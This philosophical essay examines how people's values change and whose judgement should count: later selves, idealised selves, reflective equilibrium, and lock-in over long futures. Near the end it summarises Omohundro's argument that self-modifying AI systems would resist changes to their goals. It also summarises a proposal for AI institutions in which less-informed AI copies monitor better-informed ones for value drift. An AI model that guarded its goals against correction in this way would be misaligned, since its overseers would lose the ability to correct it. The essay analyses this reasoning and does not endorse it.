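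But Parfit assumes that comparisons of how well off people are can only be rough, and the example needs a more precise one. With equal weights, changing is better if one of the later self's units is worth more than three quarters of one of the present self's, and worse if it is worth less. If we can say only that the later self's unit is worth between half and twice as much, we don't know which option is better. Pettigrew's method is most useful when one self has a great deal at stake and the other has very little, and least reliable in more evenly balanced cases, where we most want a method.

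Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, would count fewer opinions. He considers a man who knows that he will regret marrying if he marries and regret staying single if he doesn't. Bykvist argues that how a person would have felt about a life if he had never led it is irrelevant to what he should do. If the woman kept her values, she might shudder in old age at the person she nearly became. On Bykvist's view, that reaction is not a reason against changing, because she would not have it if she had changed. That seems right, and the example above is already consistent with it, since the later self's scores of 10 and 18 come from people living the lives they are scoring. But Bykvist's view doesn't resolve the conflict between what the woman wants now and what she would want after the change.

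### Ten small steps

So far we have considered sudden changes, but values usually change slowly. Suppose we place a person's values on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is what she values today and 100 is what people value in the settled future. She will accept any change of 10 points from wherever she is, but not one much larger. She would refuse to move from 0 to 100 tonight, but she would accept a move to 10, and a decade later she would accept a move from 10 to 20. If this continues, she reaches 100 after a century, having endorsed all ten steps of a change that she would have refused as a whole at the start.

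If a woman approved of each change in her values, a pollster who asked her about the latest change every ten years would record ten approvals over a century. He would find the disagreement between her original and current views only if he had a record of what she said at the start.

Parfit (1973) draws a distinction about memory that explains how this can happen. A man may remember nothing of a day long ago, but if on every day since then he remembered the day before, a chain of memories links him to it indirectly. Approval can form a similar chain, in which each self approves of the next but the first and last disapprove of each other.

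The writer Scott Alexander gives a more vivid version in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. Then someone offers him the same amount for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone. When the offer comes again, he is slightly less of a pacifist and so slightly more willing to accept. Gandhi might originally have been happy to stop after five pills, but after taking five he would be more willing to take a sixth.

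Gandhi could refuse the first pill because he foresees where it leads, but then he gives up five million dollars he could have used well. Alexander recommends that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it. He calls such a stopping point a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on options that stand out. Alexander compares it with his own habit of playing a computer game for "just one more turn" until sunrise. Early in the evening, he can decide to stop at midnight because it is a round number. When midnight comes, he should not compare stopping now with stopping at 12:10, since ten more minutes will always look attractive.

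For this to work, people who reach the fence must still object to what lies far beyond it. Suppose the woman with the 100-point scale puts her fence at 30. When she reaches it, she will be tempted by 40, but 100 will still horrify her. If she sees that one more step makes all the others likely, she has a reason of her own to stop. She would have no such reason at a fence set at 90, because 100 would then be the tempting next step. People who want to limit how far their values move should therefore set the limit early, while they still dislike the values it is meant to rule out.

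Limiting how far people's values can move from where they started can also prevent improvement. Imagine a slaveholder in 1800 who accepts only small changes to his opinions but, over a very long life, comes to believe in racial equality. His original self would have been disgusted by the man he became. If he had set such a limit at 30, he might have died a slaveholder who was kind to his slaves. His original self's disapproval is therefore a reason to examine the result closely, but it doesn't prove that anything went wrong. His approval of each small change doesn't prove that the result is good, either. The same is true when values drift between generations, except that the people who held the original values have usually died before anyone can ask them.

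### Being glad afterwards

The later self may seem the right one to decide, because she knows how things turned out. We often reason this way in ordinary life. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) gives the example of choosing to work on a paper instead of going to the cinema because tomorrow she will be glad she did, which seems an excellent reason to stay in.

The same reasoning can go badly wrong. A fourteen-year-old considering having a baby can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. She should still wait until she is older, even though her later gladness would not be a mistake. Harman thinks a mother can reasonably prefer that her child exists while admitting that things would have gone better if she had waited.

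Harman traces the error to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, the principle is that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in the future, and you won't be worse informed or worse at evaluating things by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and a better-informed future self is like an expert on it. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, which changes, so the mother has a reason for her preference that the girl doesn't have yet.

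The girl would be glad either way, because if she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and will be glad about that. Harman points out that this doesn't fully explain the mistake. When we expect to be glad whatever we do, we usually conclude that either choice would be reasonable, and for the girl that conclusion is false.

Asking which choice would make her more glad doesn't help either. In another of Harman's examples, a woman with four children can barely support her family and knows that a fifth child would leave them all much worse off. If she has the child, she will love it so much that she can't bear the thought of its not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly pleased that she chose sensibly. The worse choice would therefore make her more glad. This could mislead anyone using Pettigrew's method, because a later self's 18 may partly measure how attached she has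 become.

Harman's example closest to a change of values is someone considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. He is lazy and likes challenging authority, and he doesn't mind having either trait. He knows that the army would make him tougher and more respectful, and that he would then value those traits. He would be glad he had joined, but Harman denies that this is a good reason to join. This example is more debatable than Harman's others. If the army teaches him to look after himself, he may be glad partly because he has noticed something that was good all along.

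She allows for this, since she thinks expected gladness is usually a sign that a choice is good. The exceptions are when the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone, or when the person can't identify with who she would otherwise have been. We can use these exceptions to sort the reasons that altered humans give. A man's approval of the transition is some evidence in its favour if he approves because it ended a disease that was killing him, but not if he approves because he met his wife along the way. The woman of ninety who finds her old objections to the ban childish may have realized they were mistaken, or she may have lost the ability to imagine being someone who cared.

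Harman also applies her argument to deafness, where it is more controversial. She thinks that deaf adults can reasonably be glad nobody cured them as babies, but that parents should still cure deaf babies because deafness limits people's lives. Barnes, who defended disabled people's reports against the charge of adaptive preference, would want an argument that deafness does limit people's lives. But Harman's view of the adults is more respectful than the one Barnes attacks, since it doesn't treat their preference as a distortion. She only denies that reasonably preferring your own life shows it was the best one available.

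Governments face a version of the same problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, which steers people's choices without forbidding anything, is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection from Paul and Sunstein that when a nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, she will approve of the nudge afterwards, but only because it changed her values. A government that nudged its citizens into supporting the ban could easily pass the test. Their approval wouldn't show whether the government had manipulated them, because that depends on how it changed their minds.

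The philosopher R. Jay Wallace takes the idea of reasonable gladness further than Harman does. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), he defines affirmation as a preference that something in the past should not have been otherwise, and all-in regret as the opposite preference. Nobody can hold both towards the same thing at once. He argues that if we affirm someone we love, we are committed to affirming whatever had to happen for that person to exist. A young mother who loves her child therefore can't feel all-in regret about her decision to conceive, even though it was a bad decision when she made it. Wallace insists that this does not justify the decision after the fact. He says the same about Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, who abandoned his family for his art.

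These commitments also extend to the past. Wallace describes a "bourgeois predicament", in which people attached to expensive projects must affirm the unjust conditions that made them possible. A cellist devoted to music, for example, might have to affirm the slave trader's fortune that founded her conservatoire. Wallace concludes that, for all we know, our attachments commit us to affirming terrible atrocities, because the people we love would not exist without them. He calls this a modest form of nihilism. In *The View from Here*, a London Review of Books review of the book behind the précis, Thomas Nagel calls it "occasionally outrageous".

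The commitments may not spread so far. The essay *Can we intend the past* describes Wallace's affirmation as something like a willingness to bring about whatever was necessary for the people and things we love. But nobody can bring about the past, so it is unclear what such a willingness amounts to. A man whose grandparents met in an air-raid shelter may love his family, think the war should never have happened, and have no settled view about choosing between his family and a past without the war, since he will never face that choice.

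Whether or not Wallace is right, people's affirmation of a future can show little about it. If he is right, people would affirm almost any history that gave them someone to love, including a dreadful one. If he is wrong, people can love what a history gave them and still regret the history, so an altered human's love of her life doesn't show that she endorses how it came about.

The middle-aged Russian might be in this position. Suppose his wife had broken her promise, and he had kept the estate and raised his children there. He would then be unable to wish that the peasants had got the land. If she had kept her promise, he might have become a village schoolmaster and been unable to wish he had kept the estate. She could have predicted both reactions when he asked for the promise, but she would still have had to decide whether to keep it.

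## What idealised versions of people would endorse

The Russian's wife has reason to doubt both what her husband wanted when he was young and had never had an estate to lose, and what he wants in middle age, now that he has grown used to the income. She might ask instead what he would want if he knew everything he knew at either age and could think it over calmly.

We could treat the test case, common-sense utopia, in the same way. People today know it only from a description, its inhabitants have never tried what it bans, and people who lived through the transition may approve of it because the transition changed their values. An idealised self would have none of these defects, but we first have to decide what counts as one.

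### From Adam Smith to extrapolated volition

Adam Smith noticed that people learn to see their own conduct through the eyes of those around them, and then realise that these observers are often ill-informed or have something to gain. Because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, we imagine a spectator who is fair and knows the facts. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe prefers this spectator to more idealised ones because we can construct him from our ordinary experience of judging others and being judged.

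On Roderick Firth's 1952 theory, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer knows every non-ethical fact, and Firth accepted that any plausible account of him would be "a partial description of God". The observer's required knowledge excludes ethical facts because the definition would be circular if he needed to know already what was right. Ben-Moshe objects that we can hardly tell how such a being would react, and that it is unclear why his reactions should bind or motivate us.

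Firth's observer gives one verdict for everyone, but philosophers who wanted to know what is good for a particular person idealised that person instead. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire this approach. As Sobel describes Mill's test, one thing is better for you than another if, leaving morality aside, you would prefer it for its own sake once you knew both fully. In 1979, Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

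Peter Railton treated the informed self as an adviser. In one of his examples, a traveller feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids. Railton's test is what the adviser would want for the person being advised, which can differ from what the adviser would want for himself. Someone who knows every street in a city doesn't need a map, for example, but would tell a newcomer to buy one.

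In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to the whole of humanity, as a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at. Humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" is roughly what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were". For example, if a woman asks for box A because she thinks it contains a diamond she wants, but the diamond is in box B, her extrapolated volition is for box B. "Coherent" means that the AI would act on people's extrapolated wishes only where those wishes agree. In common-sense utopia, such an AI might repeal a ban that every citizen supports, if they would all oppose it after enough thought.

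### What "and because" adds

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the general view idealising subjectivism. It holds that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some kind of idealisation. Evaluative attitudes include desires, commitments and endorsements. "Relative to a person" means that the thing gives her reasons to act, whether or not it gives anyone else reasons.

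A moral realist could accept the definition if it left out "and because". She might think that beauty is valuable whatever anyone feels about it, and that people with full information would always appreciate it because its value is one of the facts they would know. Their attitudes would then match the value without creating it. "And because" rules out this reading by making the attitudes the source of the value.

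If a citizen's idealised self condemns the ban, a realist can still look for evidence that that self is mistaken, but an idealising subjectivist can only ask whether it is the right idealised version of the citizen.

One objection to this view is that someone could be perfectly informed and consistent and still want as much suffering as possible. An idealising subjectivist can oppose him, but she can't say that he has made a mistake by his own standards, and she thinks no other standards bind him.

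### Whether one person could know it all

Several philosophers, including Sobel in 1994, doubted that anyone could know what every option would be like. One of his examples is a first kiss. Someone who has sampled several possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody, so she can't compare all the first kisses she might have had.

The test case has the same problem, because a judge who has tried the banned experience can't then find out what it is like to live contentedly without it and never wonder about it. She could live the innocent life first, but there are many such lives to sample, and she can live each one properly only if she doesn't remember the others. Sobel considered giving the judge amnesia between lives and restoring her memories at the end, but she would still have to compare those memories from the standpoint of one particular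 temperament. Connie Rosati made a version of this point in 1995. A person may need one set of traits to appreciate a nun's life from the inside and different ones to appreciate a gambler's, and there may be no single point of view from which she could weigh both.

David Velleman had raised another difficulty in 1988, in a paper about Brandt. There are many accurate ways to present the same facts, and they can affect a person's desires differently. A table of infant deaths and a film of one dying child may both be accurate, but a rich man will probably give more to charity after the film. The condition of "full information" doesn't specify which of them his idealised self has seen.

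These objections are more serious for some questions than for others. Judging the ban requires only a fair idea of two kinds of life, but judging whether the utopia is close to the best feasible future would require knowing what it is like to be almost anything that could ever exist, including one of the merging minds.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises a problem that would remain even if full information were possible. Sobel summarises it with Enoch's example of a watch. If I want my watch to tell the right time, I have a reason to charge the battery. But if the time were whatever my watch showed, a flat battery could never make it wrong, and I would have no reason to charge it. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is hard to see why her desires should need improving first.

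Enoch thinks subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but those desires often give absurd results. Idealised desires give better results, but the obvious reason to idealise is that there are independent facts about value to get right, which subjectivists deny. The better results alone can't justify idealising, because a philosopher could devise any number of theories that fit them. Subjectivists also can't appeal to the fact that we all gather information before important decisions, since Enoch thinks we do this because we believe in independent facts about value. He concedes that a subjectivist is in a better position if she admits that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers her theory as a replacement.

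Sobel replies with the example of a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. We could do this without any idea of which flavour ought to win. The independent facts that the procedure tracks are facts about what each flavour is like. A desire that rests on a mistaken idea of something isn't fully a desire for that thing as it really is, so Sobel thinks a subjectivist has a good reason of her own to prefer informed desires.

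Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey thinks that both sides have overlooked how many roles idealisation can play, and that subjectivists do need to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the usual way.

Sobel's reply works well for the ban. The citizens dislike an experience none of them has had, and a subjectivist can discount their dislike for the same reason she would discount a child's opinion of an ice cream he hasn't tasted. But someone who tastes an ice cream is presumably already looking for a flavour she would enjoy, so tasting it only helps her get what she already wanted.

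Most idealisers hope that idealisation will do more than supply missing facts. Of the people Carlsmith uses to show the view's appeal, only Alfred just needs a fact. He wants his new puppy to be happy, and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. For a holiday, Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She may know all three cities perfectly, and visiting them again wouldn't help her decide which preference to drop. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want it. Sobel has explained why we should inform people before we consult them, but not why we should also make them more consistent or kinder, as Yudkowsky's proposal requires.

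### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

A human brain couldn't hold full information, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is kind of like happiness, and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

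In a thought experiment, Joe can create either the world preferred by Galaxy Joe, an idealised version of himself, or one where happy puppies play in the grass. Joe can see what is good about the puppies, but Galaxy Joe gravely tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculous mistake.

If galaxy Joe is the result of the right idealisation, idealising subjectivism implies that he is correct and that Joe should give up the puppies. People sometimes don't see the point of something until they are older. A four-year-old can't understand why anyone would rather read a novel than watch a cartoon. But Joe could also be turned into someone who is obsessed with paperclips and just as sure of himself. Joe needs some way to tell growing up from having his mind hacked, which is much harder if there is no independent truth about value for galaxy Joe to have discovered.

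Carlsmith adds a comparison that makes deference look even stranger. Suppose you are deciding whether to put down your old dog, Fido. With enough changes, Fido too could become a being with a brain the size of a galaxy and opinions about everything. Few people would think that this being had the authority to say what Fido really values. If galaxy Joe has more authority over Joe, we need to know why. One difference is that Joe already reflects on his values and sometimes wants to revise them, while Fido doesn't. That seems to give some authority to a Joe who has reflected for another ten years, but it is much less clear that it gives any to galaxy Joe.

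### Who chooses the improvements?

We could idealise everyone by the same procedure, whatever they think of it. The best candidate is giving them full information. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the thought that, if there are no independent facts about value, someone with full information has nothing left to learn from the world. She therefore has no reason to put off a decision.

A person could know exactly what a life of bliss is like, and what a life of friendship and discovery is like, and still be torn between them. Subjectivists usually follow David Hume in thinking that facts alone can't determine what we should want for its own sake. Those who do shouldn't expect more facts alone to resolve that person's indecision.

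The procedure therefore needs rules for resolving conflicts, such as how far to trust a simple principle when it clashes with an intuition about a particular case. In physics we can find out which rules tend to give accurate results, but according to the subjectivist, ethics has no results to check until somebody has chosen the rules. She could borrow the rules from physics, but it isn't obvious why methods that are good at finding an independent truth should apply where there is none. Some people suggest that a person should consult thousands of copies of herself, who would argue and then vote, but the copies would still need a voting system. And if we say that the copies should be calm and sympathetic, we have to explain why people judge better when calm than when passionate, which looks like a value judgement of our own.

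Alternatively, each person's present attitudes could determine how we idealise her. Yudkowsky's proposal is partly of this kind, since it refers to the people we wish we were. This way, nobody has to accept a stranger's idea of wisdom. But people are often as divided within themselves about how to reflect as they are about anything else. Someone might trust philosophers in one mood and her grandmother in another, and her view of which mood represents her better may also depend on her mood.

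It is also unclear why Harriet's views about reflection should take such priority over her other views. She wants her colleague to suffer, and she also wants to be rid of that desire. We would all side with the second desire. But both are only desires, and a subjectivist who sides with the second because it is kinder is relying on their own values, not Harriet's.

A more serious problem is that if a person's present attitudes fix the procedure for reflection, his views about how to reflect could never be wrong. Suppose a zealot thinks that the right way to reflect is to read one holy book and avoid everyone who doubts it. Whatever he concludes by this method is then correct relative to him. We want to say that he would choose a better method if he were wiser, but to let his wiser self choose, we would first have to know how to make him wiser, which makes the argument circular.

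### Two books in either order

Even a fixed procedure can have more than one result, because how a person responds to a new argument depends on what she already believes. Suppose we score a citizen's opinion of the ban from 0 (keep it for ever) to 100 (lift it today), and she starts at 50. One book argues for 90 and another for 10. If a book's position is within 45 points of hers, she moves halfway towards it. If it is further away, she finds the book absurd and doesn't move.

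If she reads the book against the ban first, she moves from 50 to 70. The other book is now 60 points away, so she dismisses it. If she reads them in the opposite order, she moves to 30 and dismisses the book against the ban. Either way, she has read and understood both books. Rereading them widens the gap between the two outcomes, moving her ever closer to 90 in the first case and to 10 in the second.

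Real people aren't this mechanical, and an idealised reader might be too fair-minded to dismiss a book because it is far from her own view. But she would still need a way to tell an absurd book from a surprising one, and she would have learned it from other books.

One response is to accept some indeterminacy. Baldness has no exact cutoff, but some men are clearly bald. Carlsmith doubts that many of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for him, however much they disagree about galaxies. According to Ben-Moshe, Thomas Carson similarly concluded in 1984 that if all ideal observers would agree on some moral issues but not others, ideal observer theory supports a position between objectivism and relativism.

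Carlsmith concludes that we should treat idealised selves as advisers and decide for ourselves which of them to follow. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see what his choices do to other people. The ghost isn't much cleverer than he is, and he trusts it a great deal. If it began to copy itself, alter its mind and build a civilisation, he would still wish it well but would become less and less sure that it spoke for him. This seems sensible, but it means the ghost can't settle what he should value, because he has to decide when to stop listening to it.

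### The utopia and its idealised judges

For an idealising subjectivist, calling the ban a serious flaw more or less implies that most citizens' idealised selves would want it lifted. But those idealised selves could still think the utopia good enough to keep, even with the ban.

Idealised versions of people would be most likely to endorse a stable but imperfect future if their values are easy to satisfy. A note in MacAskill's series describes someone who thinks that as long as she, her friends and her family live good lives, and the future isn't abjectly bad, things are about as good as they can get. She could learn everything about distant galaxies and still not want to fill them. The note adds that people reading the series probably don't have a view like this, but people who read long essays about the far future aren't typical.

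They might also endorse the utopia, including its ban, if we idealise them only slightly. Ben-Moshe distinguishes between an impartial spectator who applies a society's own standards fairly and a universal one who can judge those standards. In a society of slaveholders, the impartial spectator might consider only their interests, while the universal spectator has to consider everyone affected. The universal spectator would notice if the utopia mistreated digital beings that it owned. But impartiality alone wouldn't reveal what is wrong with the ban, because the ban treats all citizens alike. To see the mistake, the spectator would need to know something about the banned experience.

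Idealised selves would probably reject the utopia if they knew the experience well and thought a million years without it was too great a loss. They would also reject it if they had come to value happy lives in proportion to how many there are, because the utopia is so small. A galaxy-sized citizen might reject it for a reason that nobody in the utopia could understand.

There may often be no single answer to what a person's idealised self would endorse, because she may have many equally plausible idealised selves who disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a citizen has a hundred of them. Ninety-five would lift the ban. Apart from that, sixty would keep the utopia, while forty would replace it with something larger or stranger. All hundred would reject a future of misery. We could then say with some confidence that her idealised self opposes the ban, but not whether it endorses the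 utopia.

### Whether long reflection would bring people together

One citizen's idealised selves might disagree less if reflection led everyone to the same views. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would eventually reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. By this they mean wanting to do whatever is best, which excludes someone who wants to help the poor and would continue even if she learned that something else was better. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts expected this convergence so strongly that they thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future.

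People who expect convergence can point out that almost everyone already values health, wealth and freedom. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these things are useful for nearly any purpose, so people can agree about them while having quite different ultimate goals. People may also agree because they have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

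Above all, people have hardly begun to reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set off from the same spot and are still close together after ten metres. Two walkers whose directions differ by only ten degrees will be about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles. But this assumes flat ground, and if there is one hill and everybody walks uphill, they will meet at the top.

Moral realists believe there is a correct moral view that people could converge on. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that realism makes convergence more likely, but they expect the correct view to strike most people as very weird. If moral beliefs don't motivate people by themselves, people could accept the correct view and ignore it. If they do, people might avoid learning it, as some of us avoid conversations about how much we should give to charity. People also wouldn't necessarily listen to their wiser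 selves, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

This is a good reason to doubt that actual people will do what is best, but a weaker reason to doubt that their idealised selves would agree, because an idealised self has by definition completed the reflection that the priest never started. If realism is true, we can reasonably hope that people's idealised selves would converge, even if most actual people would ignore the view they converged on.

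If moral realism is false, there is no moral truth for reflection to lead everyone towards. Two people might both become classical utilitarians after long reflection and still disagree about which experiences are best, or about which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. If the best experiences are far better than nearly all the others, each person will think the other's paradise wastes most of what it could have achieved. They could settle this if there were a correct way to reflect, but a subjectivist has little reason to believe in one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt the popular compromise that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think shared human preferences are too vague to pick out such a narrow target. Humans would converge on it only if something about the world itself led them there, and that might lead aliens there as well.

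One reply is that pleasure and pain give people a common target, since part of being in pain is wanting to get away from it. But according to the notes in MacAskill's series, many people value hard exercise and sad films, which are unpleasant in some respects, so what we value can differ from what attracts us.

A better reply is that people don't need to agree about what is best. Some commentators told MacAskill and Moorhouse that, after reflection, they would expect to want other people to get what those people want. A hedonist and a lover of wilderness could then approve of the same future if it had room for what each of them values. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is a reason to expect convergence even if realism is false. But they point out that reflection may change everyone enormously. They compare someone who counts on having similar preferences afterwards to a six-year-old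 who is certain she and her classmate will be best friends for ever.

The comparison works against anyone whose goodwill depends on other people staying like her. It is weaker against someone who believes on principle that people should get what they want, since she can apply that principle to strangers. She would still have to say whether to count what the citizens want now or what they would want after trying the banned experience. Like the easygoing liberal, she would also need another principle to decide which minds to create.

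MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade between people who disagree is a more realistic route to a mostly-great future than convergence. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the first group could have the Milky Way and the second could have every other galaxy within reach. Both groups' idealised selves could endorse this arrangement, although neither would endorse the other's values. Two groups that each wanted all the galaxies for incompatible purposes would find it much harder to strike a deal. Some groups might also make threats. A person who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care gave him what he wanted.

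Trade can also fail if a majority bans something that only a minority values. Forethought lists this as one way a society could shut itself off from the most valuable futures. The ban in the test case is harder to undo because nobody alive has tried the banned experience, so no minority wants it enough to offer anything in return.

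## Values that endorse themselves

The citizens of common-sense utopia can't consult their idealised selves, but they can examine the ban by the standards they already have. They could hold debates, read the founders' diaries, and check whether their reasons are consistent. If they still supported the ban afterwards, their support would have survived real scrutiny, though only as judged by their own standards.

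### A curve with two ends

Let V be the values a group of people hold, and let R(V) be the values they would hold after reflecting by their own standards. Their values are reflectively stable when R(V) = V, meaning that reflection would leave them unchanged. Mathematicians call such a V a fixed point of R.

Suppose a number x represents a society's view of the ban, where 0 means keeping it for ever and 1 means lifting it today. One round of reflection, perhaps a generation of public debate, moves the society from x to R(x) = 3x² − 2x³. People find the arguments for the side they already lean towards slightly more convincing, so each round moves the society further in that direction.

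The fixed points satisfy 3x² − 2x³ = x, which rearranges to x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0, so x is 0, 1/2 or 1. The slope of the curve is 6x(1 − x). At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so a small departure almost disappears in one round. At 1/2 it is 1.5, so a small departure grows by half.

| Rounds of reflection | Society starting at 0.45 | Society starting at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
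| 4 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The two societies started a tenth of the scale apart and finished at opposite ends of it. Both reflected honestly. Each endorses the view it reached and thinks the other went wrong.

A society at exactly 1/2 would endorse its own indecision, so its values are reflectively stable by the definition. But if an accident moved it to 0.501, ten rounds of reflection would take it more than 0.05 away from 1/2, and it would continue to 1. Values can therefore be reflectively stable without being stable in the ordinary sense of returning after a disturbance.

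The result depends on the choice of curve. If R(x) were (x + 1)/2, each round would halve the distance to 1, and every society would end up lifting the ban. If R(x) were 1 − x, as it might be if each generation reacted against its parents, a society at 0.3 would move to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and so on forever. The model shows only that honest reflection could lead similar societies to different views. It also treats a society as one person with one opinion, who always reflects in the same way and never learns anything new, such as what the banned experience is like. It doesn't measure how good either outcome is, so swapping their labels would leave the calculation unchanged.

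### Seeing the light

A citizen might say that her values survive her own scrutiny and that she also approves of how she came to hold them. Carlsmith considers a similar test for choosing between methods of idealising people, in which the right method is one that a person would choose after going through it. He thinks this test is too easy to pass. If a process convinces someone that Y is what matters, she can easily approve of the process because it led her to pursue Y. Anyone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also get you to describe the brainwashing as learning what matters.

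The process can be much gentler than brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She may now think the book would corrupt her, but after reading it she would think it had shown her the truth. She can predict that she would approve of the change whether the book corrupts or enlightens her, so the prediction can't help her decide whether to read it.

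Someone can approve of the process that gave them their values without those values lasting. A student who joins a sect during a sleepless weekend may call it the best weekend of her life, then lose her faith after a week at home. Conversely, a soldier may condemn the war that taught him courage, yet still value that courage however much he reflects on it.

We could make the test stricter by requiring the earlier self to approve as well. The altruist could then veto the novel, but the long-lived slaveholder from 1800 could also have vetoed his eventual belief in racial equality. Or we could add more checks. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, and finds no natural place to stop. Extra copies would presumably catch mistakes caused by tiredness or a forgotten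 fact. They would help less if the problem were the original person's values, since all the copies would start with the same ones.

### Why an agent guards its goals

An agent with a clear goal has a reason to protect it, whatever the goal is. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) explains why this would be true of AI systems that can rewrite their own software. Such a system chooses actions by how well they serve its present goal, and it would assess a change of goal the same way.

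Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who suggests that it should want to burn them. Suppose the agent will save 1,000 books if it keeps its goal and burn 1,000 if it changes. The agent judges both outcomes by its present goal, which scores saving the books at 1,000 and burning them at −1,000, so it refuses to change. The new goal would score the burning at 1,000, but the agent doesn't have that goal when it decides. An agent that already loved burning books would refuse to become a book-lover for the same reason.

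Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would harm its own interests, and tell its enemies in order to deter them. It might delete part of a very long goal to save storage space if it never expects to need that part. Or it might have a peculiar goal that refers to itself, such as maximising how long its stored goal has the value zero. In all three cases, the agent changes its goal because doing so serves its present goal.

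Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies, which others could exploit, and so to arrive at a clear goal worth protecting. People don't have a single explicit goal, and most are far from reaching one. Many would like to be kinder or less envious than they are.

Whether a person has reason to guard her opinions also depends on her aim. Two citizens might support the ban equally strongly today, but one aims to keep it and the other aims to have whatever policy is best. The first has a reason to avoid any book that might change her mind, while the second has a reason to read such a book.

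### When nobody is allowed to ask

Two societies might each keep the ban for a million years, one because every generation debates it and reaches the same conclusion, the other because debating it is a crime. A historian with only their opinion polls couldn't tell them apart. In the model, the second society, which never reflects, might be at 0.6, where reflection would lead it to lift the ban.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, points out that even incoherent values could last if an institution prevented philosophical progress. It describes how an institution run by AI systems might do this by having less-informed copies of an AI judge supervise better-informed ones. If a less-informed copy heard an accurate summary of a better-informed copy's new conclusion and was confident that it broke a rule, the institution would suspect that the better-informed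 copy's values had drifted. If an argument kept causing trouble, the institution could train simple AI systems to recognise it and avoid all further exposure to it. In the extreme, the institution could halt philosophy and technology.

This kind of supervision would catch corruption, but it could easily flag a discovery as corruption too. If the slaveholder's younger self heard an accurate summary of his later opinions, he would be certain that somebody had tampered with his mind. Forethought acknowledges that the same methods can prevent both changes most people would want to avoid and changes that come from reflection and learning. It also admits that its definition of lock-in covers both a rash decision to fix one person's best guess and a society that has reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so.

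Whether reflection would lead everyone to the same conclusions matters here. Forethought thinks all institutions that took philosophy seriously might eventually behave in similar ways. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could keep different values. If reflection leads everyone to oppose such bans, then the ban lasting a million years would be strong evidence that people had stopped asking about it.

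### What could hold values in place

A shock may still overturn values that survive reflection. In the model, a society at 0 returns there if something pushes it to 0.4, but not if something pushes it to 0.6. Suppose a big enough push, such as a conquest or a brilliant rebel, has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each century. A million years contains 10,000 centuries, so the chance that no such push ever happens is about one in 22,000. For the ban to have a 90% chance of lasting, the risk can be no more than about one in 100,000 per century.

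Few if any institutions have ever been that secure, but Forethought argues that AGI would make it feasible, partly because people could preserve their values in much more detail. We can't tell what the Bible's writers would have said about dilemmas that new technology has created, because they didn't write down enough of what they thought. A future institution could store whole minds, human or artificial, and consult them.

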